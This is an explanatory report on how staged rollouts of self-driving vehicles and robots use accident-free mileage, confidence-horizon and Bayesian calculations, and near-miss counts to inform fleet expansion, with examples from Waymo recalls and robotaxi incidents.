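# Staged rollout and near-miss reporting for robots and self-driving vehicles: how early incident data should inform release decisions

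## What staged rollout, near misses and audit logs are

Physical AI, also called embodied AI, is AI that controls machines in the physical world, such as robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and humanoid robots. Staged rollout means releasing such a system in steps of growing scale or difficulty, and deciding after each step whether to take the next. Developers work this way because the worst failures are too rare to show up in testing. At each step they look for accidents and for near misses, which are events that caused no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. They reconstruct both from audit logs, the protected records of what a machine sensed, decided and did. Most of the evidence comes from self-driving vehicles, because companies have deployed them more widely than any other machine of this kind.

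### Rare failures and large fleets

Suppose a self-driving car has a fault that causes a crash once in every ten million miles, on average. The number of crashes to expect is the rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the amount of operation over which events are counted (miles here, hours or tasks for other machines):

expected events = rate × exposure

If a software fault causes an average of one crash every ten million miles, the expected number of these crashes in a one-million-mile test programme is 0.1. Assuming they occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. The developer would very probably finish the programme without seeing a crash from the fault, which would still be in the software.

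Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has a large fleet and reported more than 4 million driverless miles a week in June 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which the company filed with the US vehicle regulator, lists 3,871 cars. That is about 1,000 miles per car per week, or 50,000 a year. The figure is rough because the filing covers only cars capable of driverless freeway driving, but it is accurate enough for this calculation.

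| Vehicles | Miles per year | Expected crashes per year | About one crash every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500,000 | 0.05 | 20 years |
| 1,000 | 50 million | 5 | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 50 | week |

The fault is the same in every row, and no single car is more dangerous than any other. A ten-car pilot would probably not encounter it in a decade of driving. Existing fleets drive far more than such a pilot. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, put Waymo's driving at 6 million miles a week in late November 2026. At that pace, an event that happens once in ten million miles would occur about every twelve days. Over the 270 million driverless miles that Waymo (2026) counted through June, the expected number of such events is 27.

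This calculation assumes a constant rate. The rate can change when a fleet moves onto faster roads or into worse weather, and miles driven under the old conditions are then poor evidence about the new ones. The conditions of a rollout therefore need as much care as the mileage.

### The basic terms

A stage is one step of a rollout, defined by its software version, number of machines, locations and conditions. Changing any of these starts a new stage, even if the company publicly announces only a new city.

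The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, speeds, weather, places) in which a system is approved to operate. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it by the conditions the system was designed for, including limits of geography and time of day. Domains vary widely in size. BMW's first "eyes-off" system, the subject of *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), works only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) reports that Waymo's early service in the suburbs of Phoenix ran around the clock on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph.

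An accident is an event that caused injury or damage. An incident is any safety-relevant departure from intended behaviour, including accidents and near misses. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injury crashes per million miles. People use leading indicators to predict harm before it is frequent enough to count. Near misses per mile are the usual candidate, and *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) gives the usual reason, which is that near misses are much more frequent than crashes and crash data arrive only after the crashes. Frequency alone does not make near misses good predictors, so someone also has to show that near misses and crashes rise and fall together.

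An audit log has to hold enough to reconstruct an event. Under one set of recommendations for self-driving cars, summarised by the vehicle-regulation database GlobalAutoRegs, the log should have a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, leaves the conditions it was designed for or falls back to a safe state. The car should also record continuous data on its motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. A recorder that saves this detailed data only after an impact will hold almost nothing about a near miss.

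A release decision is the decision to start, expand, hold, restrict or withdraw a deployment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes it as a discrete judgement about one configuration of the system for one deployment, and says Waymo delays the step if it has not established readiness. Whoever makes the decision accepts some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures.

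### What counts as a near miss

*Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) defines near misses as situations that narrowly avoid a crash. To count them, an analyst has to measure how close each situation came to a crash. A common measure is time to collision, which in its simplest form is the distance to the other vehicle divided by the closing speed. A car 20 metres behind a stopped lorry and approaching at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The analyst counts a near miss when this time falls below a chosen threshold, so different thresholds give different counts from the same drive.

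Some measures do not capture how close a vehicle came to crashing. The same review describes video classifiers that label a clip a near miss when the computed probability of a crash is between 0.4 and 0.5. That probability reflects uncertainty about whether the clip shows a crash, so a classifier could label an unclear recording of ordinary driving a near miss and fail to label a clear recording of a car stopping just short of a child.

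Researchers also use the term for broken or nearly broken traffic rules, whether or not anybody was nearby. *FixDrive* (2025), a paper on repairing the behaviour of self-driving software, defines a "near-miss" as the moment a car comes within a chosen margin of violating a rule. Its worked example is a car accelerating past a 60 km/h limit, which could happen on an empty road. *Use ADAS Data to Predict Near-Miss Events* (2025) puts serious speeding and lane departure in the same class as forward-collision warnings. That may be adequate for rating drivers, but for a release decision it mixes events in which someone almost got hurt with events in which nobody could have been hurt.

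Traffic violations and near misses should be counted separately. For example, Texas officials said that Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025). Each pass was a violation, but it was a near miss only if someone was in the way or about to be. The violations still matter because, given enough passes, a child will eventually be in the way.

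A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from the system because it has malfunctioned or the driver thinks taking over is safer. *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety* (2025) counts over 160,000 disengagements in California's records since 2014, compared with over 100 accident reports. Some of those takeovers must have prevented collisions, but others were surely precautionary, and a nervous driver will take over more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Whether a disengagement was a near miss depends on what the car would have done if the driver had waited, which the count doesn't show.

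Some malfunctions endanger nobody, such as a camera process that restarts while the car is parked. The European regulation covers these too, because it defines malfunctioning behaviour by comparison with design intent. A near miss can also happen without a malfunction. A car can work exactly as its engineers intended and still pass far too close to a cyclist, because the design was wrong or because the cyclist swerved. A company that searched its logs only for faults would not find that near miss.

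### The ladder from simulation to wider service

Developers usually begin in simulation, where they can run huge numbers of scenarios and stage dangerous ones without risk. They then move to a closed course, to public roads with a safety driver, to a pilot without one, and finally to wider service. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about this process. Simulated sensors, reflections and materials differ from real ones, and software can behave differently once engineers have compressed it to fit a vehicle's computer. A closed course adds the real car and sensors under controlled conditions, and public roads add other people. The practitioners did not always follow the stages in order, and they went back to simulation when the software or the scenarios changed.

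The stages of on-road testing and service differ mainly in who can intervene. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) describes pilots in narrow areas, perhaps at low speed or only in fair weather, often with a safety driver or a remote human as fallback. Paid service follows in a larger domain, with little or no remote help in normal conditions.

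California requires some of these stages by law. Under California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. One Waymo car covers about 50,000 miles in a year. Over that distance, the fault that occurs once in ten million miles would be expected 0.005 times. The required miles can therefore reveal frequent faults, but the manufacturer has to address rare ones in the safety case.

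Because testing leaves such gaps, some proposals make deployment part of the assessment. In *Procedure for the Safety Assessment of an Autonomous Vehicle Using Real-World Scenarios*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2020) suggested approving a vehicle on condition that the company uploads detailed driving data, since assessors may have overlooked some tests and traffic changes over time. They argued that an imperfect assessment should not keep a vehicle off the road if it is safe in all currently known conditions. The global rules that UN News (2026) reported in June also require continuous monitoring after deployment. Under this approach, unknown failures first occur around the public, so its safety depends on the limits placed on the early stages.

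A developer expands by relaxing those limits: the number of machines, the places, the speeds, the weather, the hours and the amount of human supervision. Relaxing any of them can introduce failures that could not have appeared in the previous stage. California's regulator can now tighten several of them again, including fleet size, location, speed and weather.

Higher speeds leave less time to react. An obstacle 100 metres ahead is five seconds away at 45 mph and about three and a half at 65 mph. Faster roads also have different hazards. Waymo recalled those 3,871 vehicles because its cars had driven into construction zones on freeways. Weather can combine with speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which a car on a faster road may slow but not stop for a flooded lane. Tests on fast dry roads and slow wet ones could all have gone well without exposing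 it. New cities have their own layouts and traffic patterns. Longer operating hours include darkness, and de Gelder and Op den Camp give the example of a vehicle that fails only its low-light tests and so is approved to drive only from sunrise to sunset.

Safety drivers step in before failures play out, so the developer first sees how those failures end when the drivers are removed. Removing them also shifts work to remote staff, who can be overwhelmed simply because the fleet is large. A test with ten cars would be very unlikely to reveal that problem, however many miles they drove. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some also sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's explanation, quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, these requests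 came in a spike and created a backlog. Cars stood waiting in the road, and some blocked other robotaxis.

### How this differs from releasing ordinary software

Software companies have long released updates in stages. They first send a new version to a small group of users, the canary cohort, and extend it to more users if nothing goes wrong. Sanghi (2026), an engineer at the industrial vehicle company Cyngn, describes the same method for vehicle software in *Staged rollouts become safety evidence*. Before an update goes to the next cohort, it must pass a "health gate", which requires a set of signals to stay within agreed limits for an agreed time. For example, the restart rate must stay at its usual level. If the update fails the gate, the company pauses it, corrects it or returns to the old version.

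Staged rollout works well for catching faults that appear quickly, like slow processing or failed installations, but it is much less useful for detecting rare crashes. Forty cars cover about 40,000 miles in a week. If a type of crash happens once every ten million miles, the expected number in that week is 0.004.

Restoring the old version does not undo a crash. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes machines with bodies from purely virtual systems mainly by their capacity to do immediate and irreversible physical harm, including to passers-by. Robotaxi passengers chose to get in, but the people outside the vehicle have not agreed to the risk. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

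Another problem is that vehicles running the same software share its defects, whereas most human drivers do not share another driver's bad habit. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect. (A software recall is a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect in software, usually fixed by an update.) Shared software also makes repairs easier, and the corrected version reached every driverless vehicle within two weeks. But it means that many vehicles can fail at the same time, so the simple arithmetic, which assumes that failures are independent, does not hold. On March 31, 2026, more than a hundred robotaxis of Apollo Go, the service run by the Chinese company Baidu, froze at the same time in Wuhan. Gioino (2026) reported that passengers were trapped for up to two hours, and Caixin Global (2026) reported minor collisions, no injuries and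 a suspected system failure that triggered safety stops. Stopping is the standard safe response for one car in trouble, but a hundred cars stopping at once, some on elevated roads, created a hazard that no test of a single car would have shown.

A developer therefore has to decide whether to expand before being certain, since only a large fleet could provide certainty, and a large deployment is hard to reverse. The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed used mileage targets, scenario coverage, formal requirements and their own experience to decide when to move to the next stage, but they had no universal threshold. This leaves open what a developer or regulator must observe at one stage to justify the next.

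## How much accident-free operation justifies a larger fleet

Developers who want to expand a fleet often cite the miles their vehicles have driven without a serious accident. How many miles they need depends on what they are claiming. Showing that self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers do takes hundreds of millions of miles. Developers can justify a smaller claim much sooner, for example that the fleet will probably get through the next few months without an accident, but only if they had good reasons to trust the vehicles before putting them on the road.

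### Miles needed to show a low death rate

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of covering a given distance without one is e^(−rate × miles). For 95% confidence, the cars must drive so far that a fleet with exactly the target death rate would have only a 5% chance of finishing without a death. Solving for the distance gives:

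miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) / target rate

For 95% confidence, the required number of accident-free miles is about 3.0 divided by the death rate per mile. The US rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, it would have to drive about 64 million.

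The 95% means that cars at least as dangerous as the target would be unlikely to produce such a good record. It is not the probability that the cars are safe, which also depends on how likely an assessor considered that before the test.

The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person dies, reaching the same confidence takes about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Assessing the rates of less severe events takes much less driving. For example, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

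A test fleet cannot realistically drive 275 million miles before release. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, would take 12.5 years. Waymo's commercial fleet, at 6 million miles a week, covers that distance in 46 weeks. But a fleet of that size is already carrying the public, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release. If the company updates its software during those 46 weeks, no single version will have driven the full distance.

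### What confidence before road testing is worth

Before road testing starts, developers already have evidence from simulations, closed-course tests and engineering analyses. The classical calculation leaves this evidence out, but Bayesian inference can include it. Bayesian inference starts with a probability for a claim and revises that probability as evidence comes in.

A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible accident rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, used conservative Bayesian inference to get around this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. The calculation then covers every full set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

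In their main example, the assessor is 90% sure before road testing that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10% sits just above the human death rate, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to tell from safe ones. The arithmetic is easiest in odds:

- 90% confidence is odds of 9 to 1, and the target of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. The driving therefore has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.1.
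- Every mile without a death favours the safer cars slightly. Over n miles the odds grow by a factor of e^(d × n), where d is the difference between the two death rates, about 1.08 per 100 million miles.
- The distance is ln(2.1) / d, or about 69 million miles.

This is a quarter of the classical figure. If the assessor is only 10% sure at the start, the odds must grow 171-fold and the required distance rises to 476 million miles, well above the classical figure.

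The saving therefore comes from the assessor's initial confidence, and 90% confidence that untested cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers is very strong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could justify this confidence because engineers can verify them more thoroughly than the machine-learning software that does the driving. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) described justifying strong enough beliefs about self-driving cars as an unsolved problem.

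The conclusion is also sensitive to a single death, which raises the mileage the same formula requires from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The increase is so large because, in the worst case after a death, the cars would be almost perfectly safe if they are safe at all (one death in 10^15 miles, the lowest rate the example allows). A death would then be very strong evidence that they are not safe.

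### The chance of no accident over the next period

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated the chance that a system will operate without an accident for a limited further period, such as the next year, rather than trying to establish an accident rate. This is closer to the question a developer faces between two stages. If the chance is high enough, the developer operates for that period, and if no accident occurs, the longer record supports operating for another.

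The confidence horizon is the amount of future operation that an accident-free record supports at a chosen level of confidence. The calculation starts with P, the probability, estimated before operation begins, that the system's design has no dangerous faults. A system without such faults will never cause an accident, while one with them has some unknown chance of causing an accident on every trip. Accidents caused by other drivers or worn-out parts are not counted.

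Suppose the fleet has completed a number of trips without an accident, and the developer wants to make k times as many again. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past trips without an accident. Its chance of getting through the past and future trips together is x^(k+1), because they amount to k + 1 times as many. Taking both possibilities into account:

chance of a clean past = P + (1 − P)x

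chance of a clean past and future = P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)

Dividing the second line by the first gives the chance of a clean future for a fleet with a clean past:

(P + (1 − P)x^(k+1)) / (P + (1 − P)x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor uses the lowest value this fraction takes for any x between 0 and 1. The fraction is 1 at both ends of that range. At x = 0, a fault would certainly have caused an accident already, so a clean record means there is no fault, and at x = 1, a fault never causes an accident. The worst case is in between, where a fault causes accidents rarely enough to have caused none so far but often enough to cause one soon.

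For P = 0.9 and k = 5, the fraction is lowest at about x = 0.69, where x^6 is about 0.108 and the fraction is (0.9 + 0.0108) / (0.9 + 0.069), or 0.94. A developer who was 90% sure at the start that the system had no dangerous faults can therefore be at least 94% sure that it will have no accident in further operation five times as long as that completed so far. The worst-case fault in this example would cause about one accident in every 2.7 times the past operation, or one every 2.7 million miles for a fleet with a million accident-free miles.

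An assessor who considers several values of x possible can replace them with their average without making the result more optimistic, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) proved in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. The bottom of the fraction stays the same because it depends only on the average of x. The top can fall but cannot rise, because the average of a power is at least as large as the power of the average. For example, the squares of 0.4 and 0.8 average 0.40, while the square of their average, 0.6, is 0.36.

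Strigini and Povyakalo showed that treating every accident probability as equally likely, instead of searching for the worst case, is dangerously optimistic. The assumption looks neutral, but it implies that a faulty system would fail on half its trips on average, so a few successful trips are enough to make a fault look very unlikely. With P = 0.9 again, 1,000 accident-free trips completed and 5,000 still to come, it gives about a 1 in 11,000 chance of an accident. The worst-case calculation gives about 1 in 17 from the same evidence.

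Bishop and colleagues calculated how large P must be for different forecasts:

| Future operation as a multiple of past | P for 90% confidence | P for 95% confidence | P for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A clean record is most useful for short forecasts. A developer can be 95% sure of no accident over further operation equal to a fifth of the past operation, even if it was only 50% sure beforehand that the system had no dangerous faults. To be equally sure over a hundred times the past operation, it must have been about 95% sure beforehand, so the record adds almost nothing. This is a good argument for small steps, because a developer who multiplies operation a hundredfold at once is relying mostly on its original opinion of the system.

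### How fleet growth shortens the horizon

The horizon is an amount of operation, such as miles or vehicle-months, so a larger fleet uses it up faster. If k = 5 and the fleet stays the same size, two months without an accident support ten more months.

Now suppose the company adds vehicles at a steady rate. The fleet grows in proportion to time, so total operation grows with the square of time. Reaching k + 1 times the current total takes √(k+1) times as long as reaching the current total did. The remaining time is therefore:

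horizon in calendar time = (√(k+1) − 1) × time elapsed

For k = 5, the horizon is 1.45 times the elapsed time, so a year without accidents supports about another year and five months of operation. The formula works for any production rate, but it assumes the rate stays constant. If the company doubles production after five years, the horizon falls from 7.2 years to 5.8. Quadrupling production reduces it to 4.5 years.

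Growth by a constant percentage is less favourable. If total operation doubles every year, the fleet will reach six times its current total in about 2.6 years, and this horizon stays the same however many years pass without an accident.

Bishop and colleagues worked through an example with vehicles for a restricted environment. A company runs five pilot vehicles for 24 months, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With P = 0.92, it can have 95% confidence in five times as much future operation, or 600 vehicle-months. These would last ten years if the company kept only the five vehicles. If it instead adds ten vehicles a month, it has 15 in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, and uses up the 600 vehicle-months in ten months.

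The company could instead add three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, which would keep the horizon at 15.4 months or longer. It would have 41 vehicles after the first year, compared with 125 under the faster plan, but more than five extra months to notice a problem before its evidence runs out. Under either plan, the horizon lengthens again if no accident happens, because each month adds to the record.

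A developer could use this calculation in reverse. It would first decide how much warning time it needs, perhaps enough to investigate an event and correct the software, and then choose the fastest fleet growth that keeps the horizon longer than that.

### When the calculation stops being valid

The weakest input is P. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest estimating it from an organisation's earlier products, or from how many faults its verification methods usually catch. But nobody can be certain that an old product was free of faults, only that it ran for a long time without showing any. They also concede that few organisations have collected the necessary data. Careful development has sometimes produced very unreliable systems. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system,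 which was certain to destroy the rocket.

Bishop and colleagues think it is implausible that a complex road vehicle has a substantial probability of zero faults. They find this more reasonable for machines with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a heavy truck in a mine or a self-driving metro train. A developer of road vehicles can instead use the weaker belief that the accident rate is too low to matter much over the period in question.

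They give the example of a developer that is 80% sure its cars have no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres. If it wants 90% confidence in the next period, k is 3, so it could run one car for a month, then three, then nine. After those 13 vehicle-months, it could keep the nine cars running for another 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about the first million kilometres, over which such cars would be expected to have 0.01 accidents. At its late-November pace, Waymo's fleet covers a million kilometres in about 17 hours. For road vehicles, this version of the method is therefore suitable for a small pilot but of little use for deciding whether to expand a service that already has thousands of cars.

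The definition of an accident matters too. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, counted 648 reported Waymo crashes, regardless of fault, over an estimated 116 million miles in four metropolitan areas. At that rate of 5.6 per million miles, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would have about 34 reported crashes a week. Forecasting "no accident" for such a fleet makes sense only if "accident" means something much rarer, such as a serious injury caused by the driving software. Using that definition requires establishing the cause of every serious crash, which coarse logs can make impossible.

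The calculation also assumes that every trip, past and future, has the same chance of an accident, so it holds only if the system and its use stay the same. A summer record is weak evidence of safety in winter, and one test car cannot cover all the places where a fleet will operate.

Expanding the fleet can itself break this assumption. The formula treats a thousand cars operating for a month as equivalent to ten cars operating for a hundred months, but some failures, like the backlog during the San Francisco power cut, happen only when many cars are in trouble at once. The horizon covers faults that any one car could reveal, so a developer has to test for fleet-wide failures separately, for example by simulating a thousand simultaneous requests for help.

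Finally, if the system's design causes even one accident, the system was not free of dangerous faults, and P drops to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a strength, because the normal response to an accident is to withdraw the system and find the fault, or to show that the design was not responsible.

This is reasonable early on, but not later. Suppose a car meets a target of one serious accident per 100 million miles. It still has about a 10% chance of an accident in the first 10 million miles and a 50% chance within 70 million. An accident in that range could be bad luck or a sign that the true rate is ten times too high, and Bishop and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two. Once there are many events, ordinary statistical estimates of their rate can replace their method, and this happens much sooner for near misses than for accidents.

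### What old evidence is worth after a change

Companies often update their self-driving software and move into new cities, and after either change it is unclear how much of the earlier driving record still applies. Counting all of it assumes that the change did not make the cars less safe, but if companies had to start from zero after every update, they could never accumulate much evidence.

A middle course is to estimate the probability that the new version or place is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues added this to their earlier example, in which a fleet has driven 69 million miles without a death. The company then changes the software or moves to another city, and wants the same 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than the human one:

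| Confidence that the change made things no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

With one percentage point of doubt, the company needs another 19 million miles. At 80% confidence, it needs more new miles than it originally drove. Discarding the old record and starting again would take fewer miles, 69 million, but the company would have to be 90% sure of the new version independently of the old one. In this example it can't be, because all its trust in the new version comes from comparing the two.

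More miles with the old version would help only slightly. By the same formula, at 80% confidence the new version would still need at least about 160 million miles, however long the old version's record is. Old miles show that the old version was safe, but they don't show whether the new one resembles it. A company would do better to compare the two versions, for example by running both through the same simulated scenarios.

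*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, August 2026) assumes some independent support for the new setting. In its example, the same vehicle operates in the same city, first in autumn and winter and then in spring and summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, partly because 9% of summer scenarios are difficult, compared with 14% in winter. The assessor needs to support the claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

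With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter record, the worst-case confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each counts for roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. The benefit then levels off because more winter driving cannot show whether summer is like winter.

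The ratio applies only to this example. The target failure rate is about a hundred thousand times higher than the human death rate per mile, and it is measured per scenario rather than per mile. The 90% figure is also a judgement. Fewer difficult scenarios is a good reason to expect fewer failures, but summer could bring more cyclists, and the vehicle might handle them badly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assumed the vehicle stayed the same and left software updates to future work.

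The example is also favourable because it moves from harder conditions to easier ones. Robotaxi companies usually expand in the opposite direction, from suburbs to city centres, from streets to freeways and from dry places to wet ones. An assessor then has little reason to assume the new conditions are no worse, so the old record should count for less. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into freeway construction zones even after driving a great many miles on city streets.

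### Carrying crash experience between cities

Ordinary crashes happen often enough to check how well one city's record predicts the next city's. In June 2026, Jang treated this as an insurance problem. An insurer must price a robotaxi service in a new city before it has any claims there. The usual solution is to blend the city's own crash rate with the average of all cities, giving the city's own rate more weight as its mileage grows.

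The data cover June 2025 to April 2026:

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own rate | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply that a city needs about 56 million miles before its own record counts for half of the estimate, and none of the four cities had that many in the period.

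The crash rates differ too much for chance to explain. At Phoenix's rate, Austin would have had about 21 crashes, but it had 74. An assessor who assumed that crash rates would be no higher outside Phoenix would have been wrong about all three other cities, at least when counting crashes of all severities. The exact ratios are less certain because Jang had to estimate each city's mileage from its share of Waymo's total to date. If Austin's service was growing faster than the others, its recent mileage was higher than estimated and its true crash rate was lower.

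Jang also tested the predictions by leaving out one city at a time and forecasting its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed crash rates to differ between cities did much better than a model with a single rate, scoring about −30 in total compared with −133 (higher is better). Giving more weight to cities with similar roads, populations and human crash records brought no measurable improvement with four cities, and simulations suggested that about twelve would be needed to detect one. These data therefore do not yet show that the similarity measure can identify which cities are better guides to a new one, though it is reasonable to think that San Francisco is a better guide to Boston than Phoenix is.

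The forecast ranges were very wide for cities where Waymo had no record. For Miami, the 95% range ran from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the top was about 250 times the bottom. Boston's ran from 0.14 to 8.3 and Denver's from 0.2 to 3.9. The central estimates were between 0.7 and 1.2, lower than the rate in any city where Waymo had driven.

This is probably a mistake in the calculation, because the published formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. In the fitted model, the version listed in almost all the crash reports raises the rate about sixfold. Including that effect would bring the central estimates to between about 4 and 7, in line with the existing cities. The model is also of little use for judging updates, because about 99% of the crash reports carry the same version label. The public records don't show each update, though a company's own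 records would.

Because a company has so little to go on beforehand, it learns most about a new city from its first miles there. Twenty cars cover about a million miles in a year. Over that distance they would have about three crashes in a city like Phoenix and about ten in a city like Austin. If the company classified a city as Phoenix-like after five or fewer crashes and Austin-like after more, it would be right more than nine times in ten for either kind of city. It would learn almost nothing about deaths from the same million miles, since human drivers would be expected to have only 0.01 deaths over that distance.

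## Whether near misses predict accidents

Because near misses are so frequent, a company that has just entered a new city could count them within weeks and use them as an early warning of serious accidents. To turn the count into a forecast, it needs one more number:

expected accidents = near misses × accidents per near miss

If the number of accidents per near miss is stable, a company that halves its near misses also halves its accidents. If that ratio differs between roads, drivers or software versions, near misses could fall while accidents rise.

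*Estimating Crash Risk Using Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Guo, 2010) set two conditions for using near misses in place of crashes. The two must have the same or similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly associated across different settings. The second condition is easier to check because it needs only counts, while the first requires working out why each event happened.

### Near-crashes in everyday driving

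The idea that minor events predict serious ones is much older than self-driving cars. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every workplace accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. People drew these figures as a triangle and concluded that reducing the events at the bottom would also reduce those at the top. The main objection is that minor and severe events often have different causes. A refinery that prevents cuts and falls may have done nothing to prevent an explosion.

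Guo drew a similar triangle for the 100-Car study, which used video and sensors to record ordinary people's everyday driving. It had 69 crashes, 761 near-crashes (the usual term for near misses in driving research) and 8,295 less serious incidents, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. Guo also counted how often the driver reacted, for example by braking or swerving. The last row below comes from subtracting the second row from the first:

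| Conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash | Driver reacted, crashes | Driver reacted, near-crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68 | 760 | 11 | 66% | 95% |
| With the vehicle ahead | 14 | 377 | 27 | 36% | 100% |
| All others | 54 | 383 | 7 | 74% | 90% |

(One crash and one near-crash are missing from the reaction data.)

Drivers reacted in every near-crash with a vehicle ahead, but in only 5 of the 14 crashes. Some difference is unavoidable, because reacting often prevents the crash. But since near-crashes mostly involve drivers who noticed the danger in time, they may be of little use in explaining why other drivers failed to notice it. This counts against Guo's first condition, at least for conflicts with the vehicle ahead.

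According to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), some researchers consider near misses and crashes to be separate kinds of event, while others think a near miss becomes a crash if nobody takes evasive action. If the second view is right, the number of crashes per near miss depends on how often people fail to react, which could differ greatly between an alert driver and one looking at a phone.

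Guo's results on the second condition were mixed. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes differed significantly by traffic density, road surface and whether the road was straight or curved, but not by the driver's gender or age, lighting or weather. With only 69 crashes, the tests could have missed fairly large differences.

Crash and near-crash counts were closely correlated across weather conditions, with an R² of 0.99 (1 would be a perfect fit). But most driving happens in ordinary weather, so most events of both kinds would happen then even if near-crashes did not predict crashes. A better test would compare the rates per mile in each weather condition.

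### What happens when researchers pool the two

Researchers often combine crashes and near-crashes to estimate how much factors such as drowsiness or a wet road raise the risk of a crash. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) tested this method on the 100-Car data in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*. The combined estimates were more precise but consistently lower than those from crashes alone.

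For example, suppose a wet road triples the rate of crashes but only doubles the rate of near-crashes. If there are 11 near-crashes for every crash on dry roads, counting both together gives an estimated increase of (3 + 11 × 2) / 12, or about 2.1 times. The larger sample makes the margin of error roughly 3.5 times smaller, but the estimate is still too low for crashes, which triple.

Guo calls the combined result conservative, which is true for a researcher trying not to exaggerate a risk factor. But relying on it for a release decision is dangerous, because a company deciding whether to operate in rain, for example, would underestimate how much rain increases its cars' crash rate. The company could still use the combined data to identify the conditions that raise risk most, as Guo and colleagues recommend when a study has too few crashes.

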